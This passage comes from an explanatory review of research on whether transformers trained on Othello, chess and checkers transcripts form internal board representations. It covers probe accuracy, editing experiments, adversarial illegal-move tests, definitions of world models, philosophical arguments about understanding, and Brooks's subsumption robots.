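The adversarial study's more surprising claim is that the board a probe decodes from the model has little to do with the moves the model predicts. Balogh and Jelasity give four main reasons for this claim.

The board-error opponent lowered the probe's accuracy well below its level in ordinary games. If the model's predictions depended on the board the probe decodes, they should have become less accurate too. Yet against the model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent was worse than random play at making the model break the rules.

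The forced illegal moves support the same conclusion. Balogh and Jelasity checked whether each illegal move provoked by the board-error opponent would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, only 14.4% would have been. (The paper's text describes these figures the other way round, but the table's caption and the authors' conclusion fit this reading.) So in most cases the decoded board was accurate enough to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway. The share of moves that would have been legal on the decoded board was much higher for models trained on less data, up to 57.5%, so a mistaken board may explain many of their errors.

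Training a model to report the board also brought little benefit. In the Lichess next-token model, this training raised the probe's accuracy on occupied squares from 91.8% to 99.99%, but the rate of legal moves barely changed, from 99.85% to 99.83%. Balogh and Jelasity call the effect on soundness negligible. That is a bit too strong for random openings, where the random opponent's success rate after 60 moves fell from 49.5% to 34.3%.

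The last piece of evidence compares gradients. Take the vector $x$ that leaves the last layer, and ask which small change to it would most improve the predicted move and which would most improve the probed board. If the prediction relied on the board, the two changes should point in similar directions. Balogh and Jelasity measured

$$1 - \cos(g_{\text{move}}, g_{\text{board}}),$$

where the two $g$ are the gradients of the two losses. A value of 1 means a right angle. Averaged over 10,000 games, every model scored between 0.966 and 1.000, equivalent to angles of 88 to 90 degrees.

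This result is weak evidence of independence, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to a right angle. The board gradient also depends mostly on the squares that the probe currently gets wrong, and a misread pawn in a far corner may not matter to the next move even if the model uses its board constantly.

### Why edits to Chess-GPT still work

Karvonen found nearly the opposite in a study that differed in several ways. When he deleted a piece from Chess-GPT's internal representation of the board, about nine in ten of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece.

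| | Adversarial study | Chess-GPT edits |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Last of 12 | Four of 8, or five of 16, mostly in the middle |
| Notation | UCI, one token per square | PGN, one token per character |
| Probe labels | White and black | Mine and yours |
| Parameters | 86 million | 25 or 50 million |
| Intervention | Choosing White's moves | Changing the activations |
| Measure | Games with a rule violation | Legal moves on the edited board |

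Neither paper reconciles the results, so this explanation is inferred from comparing them. The difference in layers seems to matter most. After the last layer, a transformer only converts its vector into probabilities for the next token, and no later position can read that vector. In UCI notation, the next token is the square that the piece leaves. The model predicts the destination one token later, from another vector. A board read from the last layer at the end of White's move therefore cannot be used to predict the destination square. It can influence the starting square only through the final conversion, which is too simple to work out whether a piece is pinned or blocked, so any use the model makes of the board must happen in earlier layers.

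Edits to Chess-GPT's middle layers worked well, but edits to its last layer had hardly any effect. If only the last layer had been tested, Chess-GPT would also have seemed not to use its representation of the board.

This would account for most of the adversarial findings too. The board-error opponent looks for positions where the last layer represents the board poorly, but the model may have used a more accurate board in earlier layers, before some of that accuracy was lost. Training the last layer to represent the board doesn't force the network to compute it early enough to use it in choosing a move, so a model could have a correct board in its last layer and still predict an illegal move.

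The choice of positions is another plausible cause. Karvonen's edits measure the network's usual behavior, while the illegal-move opponent searches for exceptions. A network could rely on its internal board representation in nearly all positions but follow a cruder cue in the few where the opponent gets it to make an illegal move.

The remaining differences explain less. Davis and colleagues successfully edited a 12-layer network that takes moves in UCI notation, so neither notation nor depth prevents editing. The adversarial study also shares a dataset with Karvonen's. Labelling pieces as white or black is not much of a handicap in chess, because pieces keep their colour.

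Training probes on every layer of the Lichess model and deleting pieces at each layer in turn, with random vectors as a control, could settle much of this. The experiment is possible because Balogh and Jelasity have released their models. If the layer explanation is right, the edits will work in the middle layers and fail at the end of the network. If they fail at every layer, the predictions are largely independent of the probed board in these models, and Chess-GPT differs from them.

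The next step would be to examine the board encoded in the middle layers just before a forced illegal move. If that board is wrong and the move would be legal on it, that would suggest a tracking error. If the board is right, the fault lies in how the network applies the rules or in some computation that doesn't use the board. One could also rerun the board-error opponent with a probe from the middle layers. If those layers hold the board that the model uses, the opponent should become much stronger.

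### What a forced error counts against

A single illegal move shows that a model has not learned the rules of chess perfectly. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the model tracks the board and uses that information in ordinary games, because a mechanism that does this could still fail in some positions.

Adversarial play has also been tested against Go programs, which on average play far better than any human. Tseng et al. (2025) report that these programs fail catastrophically against it. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an opponent that won all 1,000 of its games against one strong program by luring it into building a large circular group of stones and then capturing the group. These programs receive the board as input, so lack of access to the board does not explain their losses. Losing a game also differs from breaking a rule, because a chess model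 that tracked every piece and knew the rules would never have to play an illegal move, whatever its opponent did.

The errors after random openings are stronger evidence against a general grasp of the rules than the errors found by search. Nobody had to look for them, and a general procedure for updating the board should work equally well whether the moves are sensible or silly. Either the Lichess model's procedure doesn't, or the model fails at the next step, turning the board into a legal move.

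Balogh and Jelasity tested only chess, so it is unknown how the Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games would do against an opponent that tries to provoke illegal moves. Its nearest chess equivalent, the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, lost to that opponent 97% of the time. The Othello model may do better, since Othello has simpler rules and its games can't run longer than those in the training data.

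## How data, model size and rules affect what is learned

The Othello-GPT trained on championship games makes about 500 times as many illegal top predictions as the one trained on synthetic games, and Vafa and colleagues found it far less consistent when different move sequences lead to the same board. Both networks have the same design, so the difference must come from the games. There are fewer championship games than synthetic ones, and they are less varied because good players avoid many legal moves, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of quantity and variety.

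### Few games or narrow games

Li and colleagues trained one network on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games, nearly 180 times as many. The two networks differed in the error rates of their two-layer probes.

| After layer | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 2.4% |
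| 6 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 12.4% | 4.6% |

After the first layer, the synthetic and championship networks differ by only 1.5 percentage points. The synthetic network then improves until layer 7, while the championship network stops improving at layer 4 and slowly gets worse. Narrow games could produce this pattern if the later layers shift to choosing strong moves. A shortage of games could also produce it if the later layers need many examples to learn the rarer kinds of flip.

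*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) favours the first explanation. It argues that optimal play teaches a network to represent only what helps to predict good actions, not everything that is allowed. It also shows that random data can be narrow. In its planning problems, random walks kept returning to earlier states, so the training data hardly covered states far from the start, and the researchers added a version of the walks that forbids going back. Random chess games can have the same problem because players can move the same pieces back and forth, but Othello positions never recur because every move adds a disc.

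There is also good evidence that the number of games matters. Toshniwal and colleagues' chess models chose legal destinations much more often when trained on more human games of the same kind. The weak Othello network that Huben, Cunningham and colleagues trained on 640,000 games made illegal predictions about as often as the championship network. The 640,000 games were probably random, since the two archives that Li and colleagues used hold only about 140,000 in total.

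Karvonen wanted to know whether networks learn the board only from random games. If so, the Othello result may not carry over to models trained on what people write, since nobody can write useful computer code, for example, by picking legal symbols at random. For chess, random games are clearly not necessary, because probes could read almost every square from his Lichess networks, which had seen only human play.

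In an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) also trained a 16-layer network on 5 million games in which Stockfish played White at about 3200 Elo, far above any human, against versions of itself rated from 1300 to 3200. Probes read 99.2% of squares correctly from this network and 98.6% from the Lichess one, and both networks had trained on 60 billion characters. (The 99.6% in his later paper comes from a run with larger samples.) Training on stronger play and fewer than a third as many games therefore didn't visibly reduce probe accuracy. The Stockfish network's small advantage means little, because Karvonen doesn't say whether both probes were tested on the same games.

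These results make a shortage of games the more likely cause of the championship network's poor model of the board, but they don't prove it. Chess pieces never change colour and the notation names the piece that moves, so a network may need far fewer games to track a chessboard than an Othello board. A direct test would train a network on only 112,000 synthetic Othello games, or on 20 million games played by a strong Othello program.

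Narrow training seems to make a network less reliable in unfamiliar positions, since Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model makes illegal moves more often after random openings. But their models trained on random games were even easier to force into illegal moves, so variety alone doesn't make a chess model reliable.

Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, trained one eight-layer network on 22,607 human checkers games and another on 16 million random ones, about 700 times as many. The best probe accuracy was almost the same, 86.6% for the human games and 87.2% for the random ones, compared with about 76% for an untrained network. Yet all 100 games generated by the network trained on human games were legal, while the one trained on random games produced very few legal moves.

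Memorisation could explain much of the apparent advantage of training on a few human games over millions of random ones. Training ran for 600,000 steps with 100 sequences per step, so the network trained on human games saw each game about 2,700 times, while the one trained on random games saw each game about four times. Joshi and colleagues report no check for copied games. Their probes also distinguish only black, white and empty squares, not kings from other pieces, although kings move differently.

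If learning strong play does make a network's representation of the board worse, training could be split into two stages. A reader of Nanda's post *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world* proposed first teaching a network legal moves, then freezing its weights and training extra layers to play well. The board would stay readable in the frozen layers, but the new layers would not have to use it, since they would also receive everything else in the residual stream.

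### How many layers the board needs

Hazineh and colleagues used the same random Othello games to train networks of different sizes, from one layer with one attention head to eight layers with eight heads each. The best network's predictions were legal 99.9% of the time, five percentage points more than the smallest network's.

In the full-size network, a linear probe with relative labels is 90.8% accurate after the first layer. Accuracy rises to 94.8%, 97.1%, 98.3% and 99.1% over the next four layers, then levels off at 99.5%. The probe is about as accurate after the first layer of a four-layer network, or the only layer of a one-layer network, as it is after the first layer of the full one. Additional layers therefore seem to build on the early computation without changing it.

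The effect of editing the board depends much more sharply on model size. Edits steer the network with four layers and one attention head per layer, but not the one-layer networks. The four-layer network has four heads in total, compared with 64 in the full network, so the number of layers matters more than the number of heads per layer.

The checkers networks, all trained on the human games, show that legal moves and a readable board can improve at different sizes.

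| Layers | Fully legal games | Best probe, trained | Best probe, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 93% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| 8 | 100% | 86.6% | 75.7% |

With two layers, nearly every generated game is legal, although the probe recovers the board hardly better than it does from a network with random weights. Going from four layers to eight makes the probe a good deal more accurate, while all generated games are legal at both sizes. If the shallow networks had memorised games, that would explain why they score so high on legality. Size also affects the speed of learning. The two-layer network made only 367 legal moves in its 100 games halfway through training and 4,693 by the end, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that two layers were not enough for legal play.

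### Seven language models on the same game

Yuan and Søgaard varied the architecture, training seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report an accuracy of up to 99% in relating a network's internal features to the board without labelled positions, which they call unsupervised grounding. They also found that the board features of different networks were highly similar.

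This makes it unlikely that the board representation is a quirk of Li and colleagues' network. It is weaker evidence that the networks use this representation, because similar training could also give different networks similar by-products. Only edits like those on Othello-GPT can distinguish a representation that a network uses from a by-product.

### One network, several sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture as Othello-GPT on variants of Othello. They trained some on 20 million random games of a single variant and others on 40 million games, half from each of two variants.

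| Game | A move is legal if it | What happens to flanked discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | flanks an opposing disc | All of them flip |
| NoMidFlip | flanks an opposing disc | Only the two at the ends of the line flip |
| DelFlank | is next to one of the player's own discs | They leave the board |
| Iago | flanks an opposing disc | All of them flip |

Iago is ordinary Othello with scrambled square names, so the token for F5 might stand for B7. Transcripts in the mixed datasets have no label showing which game they come from. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is a random guess, every network still scored at least 0.98, and training on two games lowered the score by only about half a percentage point.

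Chawla and colleagues tested whether a network trained on a mix of games represents the board in one shared way or separately for each game. They trained separate linear probes for each game and compared the probes' directions, then compared them again after applying the rotation that best aligned one game's directions with the other's.

| Compared with Classic | Cosine similarity | After the best rotation |
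|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

Random directions score as high as 0.68 because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to align 192 vectors. The Iago result is still well above that, and a second test supports it. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to the activations from all layers. They then gave the network new Classic games, rotated its activations at one layer, and let the remaining layers run. Rotating at any of the first seven layers produced nearly perfect predictions for the matching Iago game.

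They conclude that the network has learned an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the names of the squares. They are right about the structure, but this doesn't mean that Classic and Iago share a board inside the network. The directions for "F5 is mine" in the two games have a cosine similarity of 0.03, so they are almost unrelated. Because the games differ only in their names, a network that learned each one separately could well end up with two boards of the same shape, just as separately trained networks can develop similar features. The evidence for a shared board is much stronger for NoMidFlip, whose directions nearly match without any rotation.

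### Where the network decides which rules apply

Classic and NoMidFlip differ only when a move flanks three or more discs in a line. Many transcripts are therefore legal in both games but lead to different boards. For such a transcript $s$, the best possible prediction is a mixture of the two games:

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[x \in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|},$$

where $V(s,g)$ is the set of legal moves in game $g$. Suppose the games are equally likely, Classic allows 8 moves, NoMidFlip allows 10, and 7 are legal in both. Each shared move should get $\tfrac{0.5}{8} + \tfrac{0.5}{10} = 11.25\%$, the move legal only in Classic 6.25%, and each of the three legal only in NoMidFlip 5%. To get this right, the network needs some information about both boards.

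A model trained on two games appears to represent both boards in the same way except where they need to differ. Chawla and colleagues calculated how often each square differs between the games. In the last layer, this frequency accounted for 95% of the variation in the distance between the two games' directions for each square. The directions for "empty" were almost identical, because in both games a square stays occupied once someone has played on it.

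The network's middle layers identify which game is being played. Probes on layers 1 to 4 of the network's 8 estimated the probability of each game no better than a probe on the raw moves, while probes on later layers were about 90% accurate. Chawla and colleagues traced most of this identification to the MLP in layer 4, which marks the squares where the two boards differ, and to one attention head in layer 5. Switching off that head reduced the evidence for the correct game about ten times as much as switching off the next most important head in the layer.

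They then edited these parts on transcripts that fitted both games, and measured how the network divided its probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. The Classic-only moves had 48% of this probability before the edit, 68% after an edit towards Classic, and 1% after an edit towards NoMidFlip. Editing another head in the same layer had no effect. When the researchers switched off the whole pathway, the network still put 96.4% of its probability on valid moves, so ordinary legality tests would barely have detected the damage. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%.

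A network trained on Classic and DelFlank behaves differently because its training games are rarely ambiguous. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal in Classic at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and fewer than one after move 12. Given a longer transcript that fits both games, the network follows Classic rules and mostly stops representing the DelFlank board. Probes at layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with 67%. Editing the network's representation of which game is being played no longer works at layer 5, but an edit at layer 2 shifts the predictions towards DelFlank and raises probe accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%.

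The network thus tracks a second board only where training often rewards it. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixes of two games and trained each network once, so it is unclear how rare the second game can become before the network stops tracking its board.

### A theory of when training recovers the state

*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) examines under what conditions training must recover the hidden state. It models the state as $d$ variables $z_1, \dots, z_d$, each $+1$ or $-1$, which produce the observed data through an invertible function, $x = \psi(z)$. Training consists of $n$ tasks, each a function of $x$. A network can solve each task separately, or first compute a shared representation $\Phi(x)$ and use it to solve them all.

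Which solution it learns depends on a measure of complexity. Any function of such variables is a sum of products,

$$f(z) = \sum_S \hat{f}(S) \prod_{i \in S} z_i,$$

and its degree is the number of variables in the largest product with a nonzero coefficient. The colour of an Othello disc, $c = m \cdot t$, has degree 2 if the variables are its owner and the player to move, and degree 1 if the colour is itself a variable. Zhang and colleagues assume that the network picks the solution with the lowest total degree, counting both the representation and the functions built on it.

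They prove that a shared representation never lowers the total degree for a single task. With many tasks, it lowers the total if the degrees it saves add up to more than $d^2$. But if the tasks are a uniform sample of all possible functions, no representation has an advantage over any other that holds the same information. The main theorem concerns tasks that lean towards low degree. If every degree from 1 to $d$ has some chance of being drawn, the best representation recovers the hidden variables exactly, apart from their order and signs, as the number of tasks grows without limit.

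The game studies don't meet these conditions. An invertible $\psi$ would require each board to come from exactly one transcript, but different orders of moves often lead to the same board. The theorem also assumes that every combination of the hidden variables can occur, while many Othello boards are unreachable. Finally, it requires some tasks whose answer is a single hidden variable, but Othello-GPT never has to output the contents of a square. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they could drop this last requirement in many settings.

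The number of tasks is also a problem. One can treat Othello as 60 tasks, each of which is to decide whether a particular move is legal. With two variables for each of the 64 squares, $d^2$ is 16,384, so a shared board would have to reduce the degree by an average of 273 per task to meet the paper's condition. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so missing it doesn't rule out a shared board. Real training also only tends towards simple solutions. The paper's own experiments use polynomials and moving objects instead of games.

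The theory is still useful for thinking about the data. Random games reward a network for predicting whether each of the 60 squares is a legal move at every position, while championship games hardly test this for some squares. The theory also suggests why Othello-GPT labels discs as "mine" and "yours", since the legality of some moves has a lower degree as a function of the discs' owners than of their colours.

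## What counts as a world model

Researchers who accept all the results so far can still disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a world model, because the term has several meanings. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) uses it for internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model usually also covers the effects of actions. Some developers apply the term to a whole system, such as one that generates realistic video.

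### Four different claims

In the board-game studies, the term can stand for at least four claims. They get stronger from top to bottom in this table.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Othello-GPT, synthetic data | Chess models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the board | Accurate probes on new games | 99.6% of squares | 99.6% of squares in the larger Chess-GPT |
| The network uses the board | Edits that change the predicted moves to match | About 0.1 errors per edited position | Yes in Chess-GPT, disputed in other models |
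| It treats positions consistently by the board | The same continuations after different routes to one board | About 98% of tested pairs | No comparable test |
| It has the rules in a general form | Legal moves in any position, however unusual | Survives detours, but nobody has searched for failures | No, opponents can force illegal moves |

Consistent behaviour doesn't by itself establish the claims above it, because a model could behave consistently without any internal board. Gupta and Pruthi write that decoding the board at each move suggests an internal simulation of the game's states and transitions, but a probe that reads every board is evidence about the states only. Evidence about transitions has to come from other tests, such as Cao and colleagues' finding that the internal board changes as the flipping rule requires.

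None of the four claims is about planning. A network that tracks the position represents $B_k$, the board after the moves already played. To look ahead, it would also have to compute the board $U(x, B_k)$ that a possible move $x$ would produce and compare it with the results of other moves. The ideal prediction for random Othello games depends only on which moves are legal now, so looking ahead would not obviously improve the synthetic network's predictions. It might improve Chess-GPT's, since its training games come from people who look ahead, but beating a weak chess program doesn't show that Chess-GPT does so, because familiar patterns could be enough to win.

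### A definition based on the network's internals

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave actions out of their definition and ask only what it takes to represent the current state. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. Its camera films a real living room, but its network represents only the robot's place on a floor plan. The definition describes how such a simplified picture relates to the world and to the network's computation:

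$$W \xrightarrow{\ \alpha\ } X \xrightarrow{\ f_1\ } Z \xrightarrow{\ f_2\ } Y.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | For Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | The world | Othello games in progress |
| $\alpha$ | How the world produces the input | Writing down the moves |
| $X$ | The input | The transcript |
| $f_1$ | The first part of the network | The layers up to a chosen point |
| $Z$ | The internal state | The residual streams at that point |
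| $f_2$ | The rest of the network | The remaining layers |
| $Y$ | The output | Scores for the 60 possible moves |

The world model $M$ is a simplified description of the world, here the contents of the 64 squares. A modelling function $\varphi$ goes directly from the world to this description, as a person does by looking at the board. A second function, $g$, goes from the network's internal state to the same description, as a probe does. The network contains the world model if, for every game $w$,

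$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

A world model requires that looking at the board give the same answer as writing down the moves, running the network's first layers on them and applying the probe. Real networks meet this condition only approximately, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow.

Both $\varphi$ and $g$ have to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear ones. Otherwise $g$ could itself compute the board, as any overly powerful probe could. For Othello, the world $W$ has to include how the game was played as well as the current board, because $\alpha$ has to produce the transcript and many transcripts lead to the same board. The function $\varphi$ picks out only the current board.

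So far, the definition covers only what a probe can read. The network's computation passes through the model if the rest of the network depends on $Z$ only by way of $M$, so that some function $\varphi_2$ satisfies

$$f_2(z) = \varphi_2(g(z)).$$

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call such a model causally complete. They call a model causal if it determines only one aspect of the output, such as which moves rank highest.

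### Ruling out trivial cases

A network can meet the basic condition because its input already contains the world model. For example, counts of which words occur together give a rough linear picture of how countries relate to their capitals. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model **learned** only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input.

Part of Othello-GPT's board representation fails this condition, because which squares are occupied is a linear function of the moves. Which player owns each disc does seem to count as learned. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest comparing the network with a random function of the input, such as an untrained network. Probes on an untrained network predicted the discs' colours little better than guessing would.

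A world model is also trivial if the output requires it. A network trained to print the board has to represent it, as do the networks in the *Chess-World-Model* benchmark. Here, a world model is **emergent** if no simple function can recover it from the output. (The word does not mean that it appears suddenly during training.) Othello-GPT probably meets this condition. Different boards can have the same legal moves, so no function could recover the board from its ideal output. Its real outputs, however, are slightly uneven and might contain traces of the board. A linear probe trained on the 60 output scores would test this directly.

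The editing experiments are good evidence that the board is **causal**. Here the relevant aspect of the output is the most probable moves, and $\varphi_2$ is the rules of Othello. After an edit, the predicted moves nearly always match the edited board. Nobody has shown that the board is causally complete, and late in the game the network often computes the legal moves correctly before it computes the board correctly.

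The experiments do not fit the definition exactly. In a transformer, $Z$ should include the streams of all the moves at one layer, but the successful edits usually changed only the latest move's stream, at several layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat this as a series of edits to different internal states, each containing a version of the board. That is reasonable, though editing every stream at a single layer would be a cleaner test.

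A world model is **local** if it works only for part of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg introduced this idea for general language models, which may track a described scene only in one narrow kind of text. Some chess models may also have local world models. The one that Balogh and Jelasity trained on Lichess games makes far more illegal moves after a random opening, so its representation of the board may be reliable only in positions that resemble human play.

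### Judging a model by its behaviour

Vafa and colleagues define success without referring to anything inside the network. In the notation of their consistency test, where $\mathcal{C}$ stands for the legal continuations and $\mathcal{C}_m$ for those the model accepts, a model has recovered the game if

$$\mathcal{C}_m(s) = \mathcal{C}(B)$$

for every board $B$ and every transcript $s$ that leads to it. It must accept all the valid sequences and no others.

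A model can satisfy the internal definition and fail this standard. For example, a network could compute the board and apply the rules perfectly, but then set the probability of H8 to zero in a last step. A linear probe could read the board from the network's activations, and edits to that board would change its moves correctly. But the network would give zero probability to every game in which somebody plays H8, including every game that fills the board. The championship version of Othello-GPT may be a milder case, in which the suppressed moves are legal ones that strong players avoid.

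A lookup table can be perfectly accurate without a world model, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention. Tic-tac-toe has about 550,000 possible move sequences, counting unfinished games. A table that lists the legal next moves for each sequence would accept exactly the valid games. It would also list the same moves for different sequences that reach the same position, although nothing in it represents the position.

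A carelessly used probe could make a lookup table appear to contain a world model. If the table were a network with one neuron per row, a linear probe would have a separate weight for every row and could assign each one the right board. The board information would then be in the probe's weights rather than in the network. A probe trained on half of the rows could not predict the boards for the other half. It could also fit an equally large set of random numbers just as well, so comparing the results with those for a random function would reveal the problem.

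The two standards can also define the state differently. When an Othello board is full, the colours of the discs decide who won but no longer affect any move. A model that then lost track of the colours would do no worse by the behavioural standard, but it would have the wrong board by the internal one.

### Does Othello-GPT understand the game?

Philosophers have used Othello-GPT to argue that neural networks can have some kind of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds: having concepts, representing the state of the world, and grasping principles that unify many facts. They credit Othello-GPT with the second kind, in a dynamic form, because it updates its representation of the board as the game goes on.

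Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. A classifier could find a jet stream, a band of strong high-altitude wind, in a climate model's numbers even if no variable stands for one, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is linear, has a geometry that resembles a real board, and influences the predicted moves.

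These replies don't fully separate the two cases. The strength of a jet stream is roughly an average of wind speeds, so it is also linear, and changing those winds would change the climate model's later weather. The condition of emergence separates the cases more clearly, because a climate model's output includes the winds, from which anyone can calculate the jet stream, while Othello-GPT's output doesn't include the board.

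The argument from geometry is also weaker than it looks, because a system can have a board without a grid-like layout. Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions of Nanda and colleagues' probes in two dimensions and found a recognisable grid. They also point out that an ordinary program could store neighbouring squares at unrelated memory addresses, and such a program would plainly still have a board.

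Beckmann and Queloz's example of grasping a principle is a network trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised its training examples, then developed a single procedure that treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles. This procedure also works for pairs left out of training. The understanding they credit Othello-GPT with corresponds to having an internal board and using it, and they do not claim that it has anything as general as the addition procedure.

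In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) sets four conditions for understanding a property of a system. An agent must contain an adequate model of the system, and the model must track the property without memorising it. Fixed conventions, such as which token stands for which square, must connect the model to the system. The agent must be able to use the model to derive claims about the property. Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT understands both the game and the state of the board.

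The conclusion about legal moves follows fairly well, because the network predicts them, but the conclusion about the board doesn't quite follow from Freeborn's own conditions. Only the researcher's probe, not Othello-GPT itself, outputs what is on a square, and Freeborn says that a probe added afterwards doesn't count as part of the agent's ability.

Gupta and Pruthi accept that networks may have world models but deny that this amounts to human-like understanding. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer built from dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Tracing a certain domino's neighbours can explain why it never falls, but this leaves out the useful explanation, which is that the input, 641, is prime. Similarly, the Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games can track every disc without any information about why people play the game, since the moves in its training data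 weren't chosen to win.

One could count primality as part of a world model, but Gupta and Pruthi object that including such abstract facts would make the idea harder to falsify. This is less of a problem for Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because a researcher has to name $M$ and the allowed probes before testing, and the test can fail.

### Can a bag of heuristics be a model?

Another objection is that Othello-GPT has no world model because it computes the board with a bag of heuristics. Whether it succeeds depends on what the heuristics produce. Beckmann and Queloz mention neurons that track how far the game has gone and favour moves common late in the game, such as those at the edge. These neurons go from the transcript to a prediction without using the board. If the whole network worked like this, the objection would be right, and editing the internal board would have no effect.

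Neuron 421, whose rule concerns a move to A4, helps set the network's record of who owns B4, C4 and D4. Later layers can use that record regardless of which neurons set it. Singh and colleagues likewise describe a network that first updates its board, then uses it to predict legal moves. A correct board representation still counts as one if the network builds it from local rules.

A system that uses many local rules can still have an exact model of Othello, because the game's exact rules can be written as a list of local ones. Each capture depends on a new disc, another disc of the same colour further along the line, and the opposing discs between them. An 8×8 board has 960 possible captures, counting every such pair of end squares and leaving out new discs on the four central squares. A program that stored one rule for each capture and checked them all after every move would flip every disc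 correctly without any general procedure for following a line. Othello-GPT probably doesn't contain this list, since Maar's test of rules for complete captures failed.

Freeborn's account allows for degrees, with memorisation at one end and a compact general model at the other. It measures this partly by compression. A hypothesis $H$ about some data $D$ offers real compression if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D),$$

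where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write something down. A rough calculation puts Othello-GPT between the extremes. Its synthetic training games contain about 1.2 billion moves. Recording a move takes about 4.5 bits on average if one knows only which squares are occupied, and about 3 bits if one knows the legal moves and there are typically eight of them. Knowing the legal moves therefore saves about 1.8 billion bits, while the network's 25 million weights take up 0.8 billion at 32 bits each. The network saves more than it costs, which a list of memorised games could not do. Yet an ordinary Othello program achieves the same saving with a tiny fraction of the space.

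The objection is stronger against the claim that the network has the rules in a general form. The program with 960 rules would be useless on a 10×10 board, but a person who knows Othello could start playing at once. Approximate rules are also likely to fail in unusual positions, where their errors may not cancel out. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this limits how far people should trust such systems, because people can't tell from good performance whether it comes from a unifying principle or from many shallow rules.

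Even an exact world model would not show what the network could learn next. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems with the same correct map of six places and the same method for finding routes. When both receive a full report of which places are connected in a different environment, one draws a new map, but the other can only go on using the old one. Questions about the original map could not have revealed this difference, because both systems give identical answers to all of them.

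Othello-GPT computes a new board for every game, but always under the rules it learned in training. The networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on two variants can identify which variant a transcript comes from, but both variants were in their training data. One could test Wu's distinction by giving a trained network transcripts from a variant it was not trained on, keeping its weights fixed, and checking whether its predictions begin to follow the new rules.

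## Whether these models refute "the world is its own best model"

The slogan comes from Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT. Brooks (1990) justifies it in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* by saying that the world is always exactly up to date and contains every detail there is to know. A robot that keeps looking at an office, instead of relying on an internal map, has no map to revise when somebody moves a chair. Brooks adds the condition that the robot must sense the world "appropriately and often enough".

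Othello-GPT looks like a counterexample to Brooks's claim because it represents the board internally, and researchers can change the moves it predicts by editing that representation. Whether it is one depends on what Brooks was claiming and which systems he was describing.

Brooks argues against the symbol system hypothesis, the view that intelligence works by manipulating symbols. On this view, perception turns a scene into a description of named objects and their relations, and a central reasoning system then works on that description. Brooks objects that the right description depends on the task. In a classic AI puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the usual description covers boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description would be useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. Under his alternative, the physical grounding hypothesis, an intelligent system must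 have sensors and motors that connect it to the physical world, and typed input and output do not count as such a connection.

### Robots with no central model

Brooks built his robots in layers, a design he called the subsumption architecture. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour on its own, and a higher layer can block or replace the messages of a lower one. The layers consist of small machines with a few internal states and some timers.

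| Robot | Behaviour | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | Kept away from people and obstacles, wandered, headed for distant places | Treated each sonar echo as a push and added up the pushes |
| Tom and Jerry | Toy cars that followed moving objects without hitting them | Four one-bit distance sensors on each car, and one chip with 256 logic gates |
| Genghis | Walked over rough ground on six legs | Separate control of the motors, with no central record of the legs' positions |
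| Squirt | Hid in dark corners, then moved towards earlier noises | A light sensor, two microphones and a 1,300-byte program |

The clearest example of the slogan in practice is Herbert, a larger robot that wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its modules coordinated by sensing the world instead of by sharing a record of it. The part that found cans turned the robot until its arm lined up with one, but it sent no message to the arm. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels and started a search when they stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. No part of the robot predicted what would happen next, so if a person handed Herbert a can, the arm retracted as if the robot had found the can itself.

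### How much Brooks was claiming

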